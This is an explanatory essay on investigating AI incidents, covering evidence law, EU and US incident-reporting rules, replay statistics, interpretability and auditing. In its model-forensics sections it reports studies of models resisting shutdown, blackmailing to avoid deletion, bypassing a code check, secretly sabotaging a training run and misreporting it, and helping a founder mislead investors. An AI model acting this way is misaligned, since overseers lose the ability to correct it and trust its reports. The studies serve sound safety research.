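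JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify* reports that the committee that drafted the 2023 amendment also warned forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty, or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", if their method is subjective and could be wrong. An AI investigator who labels a finding "high confidence" should therefore expect the opposing lawyer to ask how often her high-confidence findings turn out to be false, a question she could rarely answer at present.

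### The proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts. It is less clear what happens if a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from somebody who merely pressed the button and has no idea how the software works. Jesse Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin likewise points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

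The committee proposed to fill the gap with a new Rule 707. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes the 2025 version, which covered "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. The rule would have required a court to find that the evidence met Rule 702's requirements, unless it came from a basic scientific instrument. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

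Furman reports that most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem yet that needed a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the system, and some thought good validation tests could be enough.

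In May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice. The draft's explanatory note tells judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the training data suit the population in the case
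- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether somebody can reproduce the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can get access to the system.

According to the note, the court should usually find that the method hasn't met the standard if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The party could still succeed by having an expert describe the training and by showing a low error rate.

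Instead of sending this redraft out for comment, the committee decided to consult technologists first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated at the time that no version could take effect for more than three years. At the consultation in Boston on 15 October, panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. Rule 707 is therefore not in force and may never be. Bellin looks to the hearsay rules for a solution, but the committee thought they probably wouldn't apply. Hearsay rules exist largely because the other side can't cross-examine an absent speaker, and it can't cross-examine a machine either.

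Even if it took effect, Rule 707 would cover only part of the evidence in an AI investigation. Suppose a client sues the financial firm and offers a transcript in which the assistant recommends a fraudulent product. If she uses it to prove that the assistant made the recommendation, the transcript is a record of the event, and the main question is whether it is genuine. If she also relies on a passage in which the assistant explains why it chose the product, she is asking the court to accept machine output as an opinion about the cause. That looks much more like the evidence the committee had in mind. The same would be true of a language model's summary of the logs if an investigator submitted it without testifying.

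A separate draft covers deepfakes, which it defines to include fabricated text as well as images and sound. A party claiming a transcript was fake would first have to produce evidence that could support the claim. The other side would then have to show that the transcript was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The committee has held this draft back too. In a survey of 931 federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with a deepfake challenge.

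### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, AI providers may have to report an incident before anyone has proved what caused it. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or rank emergency calls. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

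The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days at most. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which is broadly a breach of the law that harms people in several countries. A provider that doesn't yet have the full facts can file an incomplete report and add to it later.

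Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls puts a man with chest pains at the bottom of the queue, and he dies before an ambulance arrives. The provider must report the death within 10 days, even if no doctor has yet established whether he would have survived if the ambulance had come sooner. It can leave that question for the follow-up.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. It must inform them before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act does not require the provider to leave a dangerous system running. The provider could stop the ranking software and have people sort the calls while engineers preserve a copy. Retraining the model to see whether the fault goes away is more of a problem, unless the engineers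 work on the copy or tell the authorities first.

Article 73 places this restriction on the provider, but the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, may hold evidence that is just as easy to spoil. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. The Act's separate duties to keep automatic logs should give both parties records to investigate.

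Under the original Act, Article 73 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses such as recruitment and credit, and the later one is for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, so a lawyer could argue that its starting date never moved. That probably makes little practical difference, because the duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and no one clearly has it until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply.

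Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that Article 73 doesn't have.

### Reporting in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

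The definition is narrow. It covers the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk such as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. An unauthorised transaction by the financial firm's assistant wouldn't qualify unless it fell into one of these categories, however many clients lost money.

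New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq (2026) reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and the main remaining difference on incidents is its shorter reporting deadline. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| | EU, Article 73 | California | New York |
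|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | The usual deadline is already short |
| In application | In practice from December 2027 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

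A short deadline informs the authorities early but leaves less time to find out what happened. Accordingly, the California report has to give the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The reporting section doesn't require an investigation of the cause, and it has no equivalent of the European restriction on altering the system. A Californian developer could comply fully and still retrain the model before an outside investigator saw it, unless a lawsuit or another law required the developer to preserve the evidence.

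### Investigating without blame

Aviation authorities have long separated finding the causes of an accident from assigning blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. US federal law goes further and bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages arising from the accident (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)).

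Under the board's regulations, the bar covers the board's own reports, which contain its conclusions and the probable cause, but not its investigators' factual reports, which litigants can use. The board's staff can testify about what they saw, but not give opinions. The statute mentions only civil actions for damages, so it doesn't address criminal trials. Airlines and manufacturers help with the investigation because the board needs their knowledge, but lawyers and insurers may not take part.

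The main argument for this separation is that people speak more freely if their words are less likely to be used against them in a lawsuit. An engineer who ignored a warning about an assistant's behaviour may be the only person who knows why the warning seemed unimportant. If she expects her account to be read out in court, she will probably talk to a lawyer before she talks to the investigator.

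Claimants in a liability case try to show that a particular party broke a duty and caused the damage, so they have little reason to keep investigating once they have enough to win against one party. A safety investigator wants to find every condition that someone could change. In the Uber case, the prosecution ended with one woman's plea, although the board had also criticised the company and the state. A company can also accept a recommendation more easily if doing so isn't an admission of fault.

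Victims have good reasons to object. Herzberg's family could learn a lot from the board's report, but it wouldn't compensate them or punish anyone. A family that went to trial would have to pay its own experts to prove the cause again, and couldn't show the jury the best available analysis. A negligent company might also welcome a system in which the most thorough account of its conduct can't be used against it in a claim for damages.

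The objection is stronger for AI than for aircraft. Wreckage is physical, so several experts can examine it, and the safety board can compel witnesses and companies to produce evidence. After an AI incident, the provider holds much of the evidence. If the provider cooperates with a confidential safety inquiry but refuses to give the victims any of it, keeping the two inquiries separate leaves the victims worse off than an airline passenger's family.

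A better arrangement would let both inquiries share the evidence but keep their conclusions separate. The safety investigator would preserve the model, logs and documents, and a court could order that claimants' experts get access to them. The investigator's interviews and opinions would stay out of the lawsuit. This wouldn't remove all the engineer's fears, because the logs might still incriminate her, but it would protect the account that only she can give. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has proposed independent investigations of AI incidents, and whoever sets up such a scheme will have to decide who else may use the evidence it gathers.

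European law is also making it easier for victims to prove their case. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI systems, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The directive partly addresses unequal access to evidence by shifting the burden to the party that has it.

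### What a set of replays can prove

An invented example shows how the same experiment can satisfy one purpose and fail another. The financial firm's assistant transferred a client's savings without authorisation. A suspect document in the firm's store may have prompted the transfer, but nobody logged the text the assistant received, so the investigator doesn't know whether it retrieved the document. Records show that the assistant retrieved it in about one in five similar requests, so she starts with a probability, or prior, of 20 percent that it did so this time.

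She then replays the client's request, using the same version of the model. The unauthorised transfer recurs in 12 of 40 replays with the document present, and in 1 of 40 without it. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the transfer is in the two situations:

(12/40) / (1/40) = 0.30 / 0.025 = 12

She updates the prior by converting it to odds and multiplying by this ratio. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 12 gives odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 percent probability that the assistant had the document in front of it.

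The weak point is that the second set had only one transfer in 40 replays. The true rate could be well above the observed 2.5 percent, since the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is about 13 percent. At 13 percent, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 2.3, the odds to 0.57 and the probability to about 36 percent.

| Decision | At 75 percent | At 36 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the document from the store | Enough | Enough |
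| Recommend a safeguard against similar documents | Enough | Enough, if the report calls it a possible cause |
| Report a "reasonable likelihood" of a link, if the law covers the system | Enough | Arguably enough |
| Find it more likely than not in a civil case | Enough | Too low |
| Find clear and convincing evidence | Borderline | Too low |
| Convict beyond reasonable doubt | Too low | Too low |

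The 36 percent is deliberately pessimistic. A common correction for small samples adds one success and one failure to each set, giving 13 of 42 and 2 of 42. The ratio is then 6.5 and the probability 62 percent, which is still more likely than not. Running more replays would help more than debating the correction. If the investigator ran 400 replays without the document and saw 10 transfers, the rate would still be 2.5 percent, but even the pessimistic calculation would give a probability above 60 percent.

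No number of replays would settle the prior. The firm's opponent might say that the assistant retrieved the document in only one in 20 closely similar requests. With that prior of 5 percent, the ratio of 12 gives a probability of just 39 percent. The investigator should therefore report the ratio and the prior separately, so that a court can accept her experiment even if it rejects her prior.

The 75 percent is the probability that the document was present, but the client cares about whether the document caused the transfer, which the assistant might have made anyway. Assuming that the document never prevents a transfer, it accounts for 27.5 of the 30 percentage points in the first set of replays, or 11 of every 12 transfers. Multiplying 75 percent by 11/12 gives a probability of about 69 percent that the document was present and that the transfer would not have happened without it. That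 is enough for an ordinary civil claim but below what the surveyed judges wanted for clear and convincing evidence.

If the firm had logged what the assistant received, and the document was in the log, the investigator wouldn't need a prior. The probability that the document made the difference would be 11/12, or about 92 percent. Even with the pessimistic rate of 13 percent for the second set, it would be about 56 percent.

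## Interpretability: explaining a model and explaining an event

Suppose an online shop's AI assistant refunds an angry customer 900 euros for a sofa, against the shop's policy. An interpretability researcher would usually ask why the assistant grants improper refunds at all, and might discover that angry messages make them more common. A forensic investigator has to find out why it granted this one. The customer was angry, but someone may also have mistyped the purchase date, which made the sofa seem to be within the return period.

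Philosophers distinguish general causation, which relates kinds of events, from singular causation, which relates two events that happened. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "Smoking caused this man's lung cancer" is a singular one. The singular claim can be false even if he smoked for years, because asbestos may have caused his tumour. A singular claim can also be true when the general claim is false. If a garbled word in one message led the assistant to issue a refund, the garbling caused that refund, even if garbling usually makes refunds less likely.

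Most claims in interpretability research are general, because a developer who wants to improve a model cares about what it will do in future. Someone investigating a single event can still use the techniques, provided she knows how much each one helps to explain that event.

### Techniques an investigator might borrow

Most of these techniques require white-box access.

Probing tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. For example, a researcher labels a thousand customer messages as angry or calm, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier also works on new messages, the activations at that layer contain information about anger. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000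 Hours that he had become a convert to probes because this simple and rather boring technique works.

An investigator could apply the probe to the sofa customer's message and report that the model had represented his anger, but that wouldn't show that the anger affected the decision. A clerk can notice that a customer is angry and still follow the policy. In the lecture notes *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) distinguishes the representational evidence that probes provide from the causal evidence that researchers get by changing the activations.

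Ablation and steering are two ways to change a model's activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as an angry tone. In ablation, the researcher runs the model on a set of requests, runs it again on the same requests while removing the feature at every step, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. In steering, she adds the feature to runs where it was missing and checks whether the behaviour appears.

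If improper refunds fall sharply after ablation, the feature matters to the assistant's refund decisions in general. But if the feature also helps the model identify complaints, refunds could stop as a side effect, because the assistant no longer identifies the message as a complaint. With steering, a researcher can push a feature far beyond the values it reaches in ordinary use, so the result may have little to do with the sofa case.

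Attribution graphs come closer to explaining a single event, because each graph traces how a model got from one prompt to one output. Researchers build a replacement for parts of the model out of interpretable features and run the prompt through it. They calculate how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output, discard the weak links, and group related features. They then ablate some of the features in the original model to check whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

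In 2025 Anthropic published a collection of these graphs for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in Transformer Circuits Thread, its online series on interpretability. They showed the model working through intermediate steps before it answered, and considering words well before it wrote them. Sometimes they revealed worrying reasoning that wasn't apparent from the answers alone. But the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. An investigator who gets a muddled graph can't switch to another prompt, as a researcher can, because she has to explain the one from the incident. If the agent reached its decision after dozens of pages of messages and tool results, her chances of getting satisfying insight are probably worse than one in four.

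With training-data attribution, the investigator looks further back, to the examples the model learned from. The most direct test is to change the examples that rank as most influential and train again. *Probe based data attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes such a test on OLMo 2, a family of open models. A harmful behaviour had emerged during a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Goodfire ranked the pairs, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated the stage. It then measured how often the retrained models responded harmfully to 120 new prompts, compared with a model retrained on the original data.

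Retraining the financial assistant without the poisoned examples would show whether they caused its tendency to recommend the fraudulent product. But the retrained assistant might still recommend the product occasionally, so this wouldn't establish whether a particular client would have received different advice without those examples.

A provider that has kept a trusted version of its model can also subtract that version's weights from the current model's. Finding no difference is the most useful result, because it rules out every explanation that involves a change to the weights since the trusted version. Any differences are hard to interpret from the raw numbers, so investigators also compare how the two versions behave. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) uses an AI agent for this comparison. The agent can inspect the fine-tuning data and question both the original and the fine-tuned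 model, and it then rates how harmful the fine-tuning was.

That rating concerns the model as a whole. To connect it to the sofa refund, the investigator would give both versions the customer's exact request many times. If the trusted version granted the refund just as often, the change in the weights probably made no difference that day.

### From a tendency to one event

Say the investigator ablates the anger feature, and the share of runs with an improper refund falls from 30 percent to 5 percent. She wants to know how likely it is that the refund on the sofa depended on the feature. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first presented in 2000, call this the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. In the simplest case, it equals the drop in the rate divided by the original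 rate:

(0.30 − 0.05) / 0.30 = 0.83

In 100 runs with the feature, the assistant grants about 30 improper refunds. It would have granted about 5 of them anyway, so the other 25 depended on the feature. The investigator can't tell which 25, so she gives each of the 30 an 83 percent probability of having depended on it. The same reasoning gives the estimate that a suspect document accounted for 11 of every 12 unauthorised transfers.

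The calculation assumes that the feature never prevents an improper refund. But the feature might also make the assistant pass the angriest customers to an employee, who refuses them. Without the feature, the assistant would handle those customers itself, and the 5 remaining refunds might all go to them. All 30 original refunds would then have depended on the feature. If the investigator can't rule this out, the true figure could be anywhere from 83 to 100 percent.

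She must also assume that there is no confounding. Customers may be angrier when the shop has recorded the wrong purchase date, and a wrong date can lead to a refund even when the feature is inactive. If she only compared old conversations with and without the feature active, she would attribute refunds to the feature that the wrong dates caused. Ablation avoids this problem in her own runs, but the sofa refund wasn't one of them. Suppose the sofa customer's date was wrong, and conversations with a wrong date end in a refund 60 percent of the time with the feature and 50 percent without it. The probability that the feature was necessary drops to 10/60, or about 17 percent.

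Tian and Pearl describe an invented lawsuit in which the error is in the opposite direction. A man died after taking a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people who received the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't, which suggests a probability of only 12.5 percent that the drug killed him. But among people who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

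Half of this population chose the drug, so the deaths among non-users amount to 14 per 1,000 people overall. That is exactly the rate at which people would die if nobody took it. Everyone who would have died without the drug must therefore have been among those who didn't take it. The man did take it, so he would have lived without it, and the probability that the drug was necessary for his death is 100 percent. Tian and Pearl made up the numbers, but an investigator who has only ablation results could make the manufacturer's mistake. Logs that show when the feature was active in real conversations could substantially raise or lower her estimate.

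According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk. Without confounding, a doubled risk means a probability of necessity of at least 50 percent, which matches the civil standard of proof. In the refund example, the feature multiplies the rate by six.

An engineer who wants to know what the feature does in general needs a different number from the same experiment, the probability of sufficiency. This is the probability that the cause would have produced the effect in a case where neither occurred. Under the same assumptions, it is (0.30 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 26 percent. The sofa refund probably depended on the feature, even though switching the feature on would turn only about a quarter of refusals into refunds. Tian and Pearl link necessity to singular causation and sufficiency to general causation, and they think a good explanation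 should cover both.

They also warn that both measures are too crude for events that unfold in stages. An assistant that reads a complaint, looks up the order and consults the policy can go wrong at any of those steps. Outcomes can also have more than two values, and *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to outcomes with ordered levels, such as no refund, a partial refund and a full one.

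A doctor can't bring the dead man back and withhold the drug, but an AI investigator could rerun the sofa conversation itself without the feature if the shop kept the model, the full input and the random seed. A single rerun would still be an imperfect comparison, because once one word of the answer changes, the remaining random choices apply to a different text. She would therefore need many reruns.

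### Why a model did something

Some AI safety researchers call their work "model forensics". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term for finding out, after a model is caught taking a harmful action, why it did so. The cause matters because a simple filter might prevent a repeat if the model misunderstood its instructions, but a model that knew the user would object and went ahead anyway might get round the filter too. The essay reserves "misalignment" for knowing violations and uses "mistake" for harm that the model didn't realise it was causing. It lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers found a benign explanation.

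One of them is apparent self-preservation. Palisade Research, a non-profit, had reported that models solving maths problems sometimes sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions. Partway through the task, the model learned that its next request for a problem would trigger the shutdown. They counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately.

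In 1,000 runs without advance warning, the model complied 7 percent of the time. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied 84 percent of the time. In the remaining runs, it wrote in its reasoning text that it had to finish the maths or at least save its progress. When they then stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, compliance rose to 100 percent, and it stayed there even when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in 500 runs with the clarified instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear priorities explained the resistance better than a survival drive did.

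In a run where the model resisted despite the ordinary warning, the probability of necessity is (0.16 − 0) / 0.16 = 1, so the unclear priority was almost certainly necessary for the resistance. That doesn't settle the motive, because a model with a mild preference for staying switched on might obey a clear order but act on the preference when the order was vague. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this possibility and claim only that the experiment provides little evidence for it.

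Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The results also depended on how clearly the researchers worded the instruction and where they put it. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt.

In another of the ten cases, people threatened to delete Claude Opus 4.1, and it blackmailed them in 86 percent of runs. The prompt included a sentence telling it to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that sentence, the rate fell to 18 percent. If the sentence never prevented blackmail, it was necessary in about 79 percent of the runs with blackmail. The blackmail that occurred without the sentence still needs an explanation.

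*Why did my model do that?*, by Aditya and Gerson, studied a behaviour with several causes. They asked Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs. Aditya and Gerson then removed the possible reasons for the warning, separately and together. The last column of the table applies Tian and Pearl's formula to these results.

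| What they removed | Runs with a warning | Probability that it was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical content | 35% | 46% |
| Legal concerns alone, or the risk to investors alone | about 55% | about 15% |
| Several major factors together | about 3% | about 95% |
| All the surveillance content | 0% | 100% |

The ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single factor, so a researcher could correctly call it the main cause of the behaviour. But assuming it never discouraged a warning, fewer than half of the warnings depended on it, because the other factors were often enough without it. A claim that it caused one particular warning would therefore not meet the civil standard of proof, which is "more likely than not".

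Testing factors one at a time can also hide a cause. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but once Aditya and Gerson had removed several other factors, the same change lowered the rate from 18 to 13 percent. When they varied the recipient, the model warned the company's board in 88 percent of runs, a reporter in 29 percent and landlords in 11 percent, which suggests that it mattered how much money the recipient stood to lose.

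The model's own explanations were a poor guide, because the reason it gave most often was not the one with the largest effect. A comment on *Why did my model do that?* points to a related result with Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, which had read a file containing a secret number. The model called reading the file legitimate 80 percent of the time when researchers asked about its own conduct, but never when they described the same conduct in the third person. Investigators should expect the same problem when they ask an agent to explain its actions.

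Aditya and Gerson used no internal techniques, although they chose open models that would have allowed some. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper from the same line of research, recommends reading the chain of thought for possible explanations and then changing the environment to test them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards problems where it can measure progress with today's systems.

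One case from this research shows how an investigator can test a motive. Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small change to a software library, but an automatic check blocked the change until someone fixed many existing errors. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the check, violating its instructions. Its reasoning text often included remarks about how much work it would take to fix the errors.

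The model cheated less when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never advised other people to leave the errors, which it should sometimes have done if it had honestly believed that they should stay. When the researchers let it choose how widely a reviewer would look, it didn't choose the narrow review, which would have missed the shortcut, any more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly defying the user. They also warned that it might have suspected a test or found the choice of review confusing.

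Developers have begun to include such investigations in system cards, their reports on new models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5. Testers had planted false and damaging claims about Anthropic in the model's search results, and the model made up different results. This looked like deception on the company's behalf. Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the planted text for a prompt injection, which it was trained to ignore. The card for Claude Mythos Preview attributes some overly aggressive actions to excessive eagerness to complete the user's task.

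Those explanations may well be right, but Anthropic, like any provider investigating its own models, had an interest in the outcome. The essay says model forensics should be neutral and able to incriminate a model as well as exonerate it. Outsiders would find it easier to believe the investigation was neutral if someone other than the developer had repeated the tests.

### Is explaining one transcript forensics?

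The distinction is hardest to draw when a researcher sets out to explain a single troubling transcript. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) presents several such transcripts. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent for an AI company and objected to a planned experiment. When the team went ahead, the model secretly altered the training run and reported that it had gone normally. It admitted the change only when a colleague asked direct questions.

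Lynch and colleagues judge why a model acted as it did by examining what it appeared to believe, what else it could have done, its reasoning text, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They ran the same scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. The only other model to hide an intervention was Kimi K2.6, which did so once.

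There is a good argument that this is forensics. The researchers start from an act that has already happened, ask what caused it and test rival explanations. They have published the transcripts, so critics can check their reading. The answer could also have serious consequences, since a company might restrict or withdraw a model it believed had deceived its staff. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* compares the work to analysing DNA and fingerprints.

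A researcher can explain a transcript convincingly without being able to defend the explanation against an opponent. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose poisoning well enough to start treatment, but a pathologist who testifies about it must also show that the blood sample came from the right patient. A researcher who has only a transcript may be unable to prove which version of the model produced it or what was in the files it refers to. Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to look for traces from every stage of a system's life cycle, whichever stage they suspect, but a transcript covers very little of that cycle.

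*If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges much of this and says that companies must at least save the message history and snapshots of the files. If live outside services would make a replay unreliable, it suggests having a language model imitate their responses. Such a replay might be good enough to generate hypotheses, but an opposing lawyer would point out that a language model had made up part of it.

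The method can also have weaknesses. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they searched deliberately for interesting failures and then chose the clearest transcripts. They also infer what a model understood in one run partly from what it did in another. In a second simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors. In a similar run, it recognised the problem and refused. The refusal shows that GPT-5.5 could recognise the fraud, but it is much weaker evidence that the model did so in the run where it helped. In that transcript, it never said that it was concealing fraud.

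Gemini's suspicion that it was in a test may also have affected its behavior. It mentioned the possibility in 12 of its 20 runs and covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8. Those numbers are too small to show whether the suspicion made a difference. Lynch and colleagues chose a main transcript in which Gemini doesn't mention a test, but they admit that this can't rule out a subtler awareness of one.

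The reply seems right about most current work of this kind, which is better described as diagnosis. The Gemini case also took place in a simulation, so there was no incident to investigate. But neither the question nor the researcher's job title prevents her work from becoming forensics. If the transcript came from a real deployment, she could preserve it, the files and a record of the model version. She could also write down what each explanation predicts before running the tests, and give her material to someone who wants to prove her wrong.

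An investigator would still need to know how often her method gets the motive wrong. *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments, because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a test in which the true reasons are known. Researchers prepare two models that take the same harmful action, one deliberately and the other by mistake, and an investigator has to write a report that incriminates only the model that acted deliberately.

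In a rough trial of the idea, researchers gave two models the task of repaying a friend. One model had hidden instructions to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. The other completed an ordinary run, and the researchers then edited the record so that the wrong address appeared throughout. An investigator who examined several hundred such pairs, without being told which record had been edited, could tell a court how often her method wrongly finds a model at fault.

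## Auditing: judging a system against criteria

An auditor decides what counts as acceptable before she looks at the evidence. An online shop might ask her whether its AI assistant grants improper refunds in fewer than one case in 500. If she finds a rate of one in 2,000, the assistant passes. She doesn't have to explain why any particular improper refund was granted, whereas a forensic investigator does, however rare such refunds are.

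*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An audit is meant to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. It consists of verification (confirming specific claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model) and evaluation (measuring or analysing something, such as how often the model gives dangerous advice).

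### How an audit works

The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard, a contract or the organisation's own policy. They should be precise enough that two auditors would grade the same refund alike. "Refunds a purchase only within 30 days of delivery" is almost precise enough, but "treats customers fairly" is too vague. Precise criteria can still be easy to meet. If the shop's policy doesn't mention furniture that customers have damaged themselves, the assistant can pass the audit even if it refunds every sofa a customer has broken.

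An audit's scope is the system, period and questions it covers. The auditor and the shop might agree to limit the audit to refunds in Germany from April to June, under the current version of the model. She usually can't check every case, so she takes a sample. She can draw past complaints from the logs, which show how the assistant treated real customers, or write test complaints, which can cover situations that haven't come up yet.

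Next she gathers evidence on each case, preferably from a source that doesn't depend on the system she is auditing. To check whether a return was in time, she would look up the delivery date in the courier's records rather than trust the date the assistant used. She may also interview staff and read the instructions they work from.

An audit ends in an opinion. Financial auditors can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that lists exceptions, or an adverse one. They can also decline to give one if they couldn't get enough evidence. AI auditing has no settled terms like these yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard report that covers the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning.

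An investigator can't fix her scope in this way. Suppose she is looking into the 900-euro sofa refund. The conversation leads her to the order database, where she finds that somebody changed the purchase date, and that change leads her to an employee in another department. An auditor who found the altered date would record an exception and might recommend an investigation, then move on to the next complaint in her sample.

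Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge, so the contrast isn't absolute. But even a widened audit must end in a judgement on whether the assistant meets the criteria. The finding that an employee mistyped the date can fully answer the investigator's question without settling whether the shop broke any rule. And the shop could fail an audit because managers never documented their approvals, even if every refund was correct.

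### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 test complaints and finds no improper refunds. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the assistant passes each trial with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes all 3,000 with probability (1 − *p*)^3000. For a 95 percent upper limit, she finds the rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

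(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

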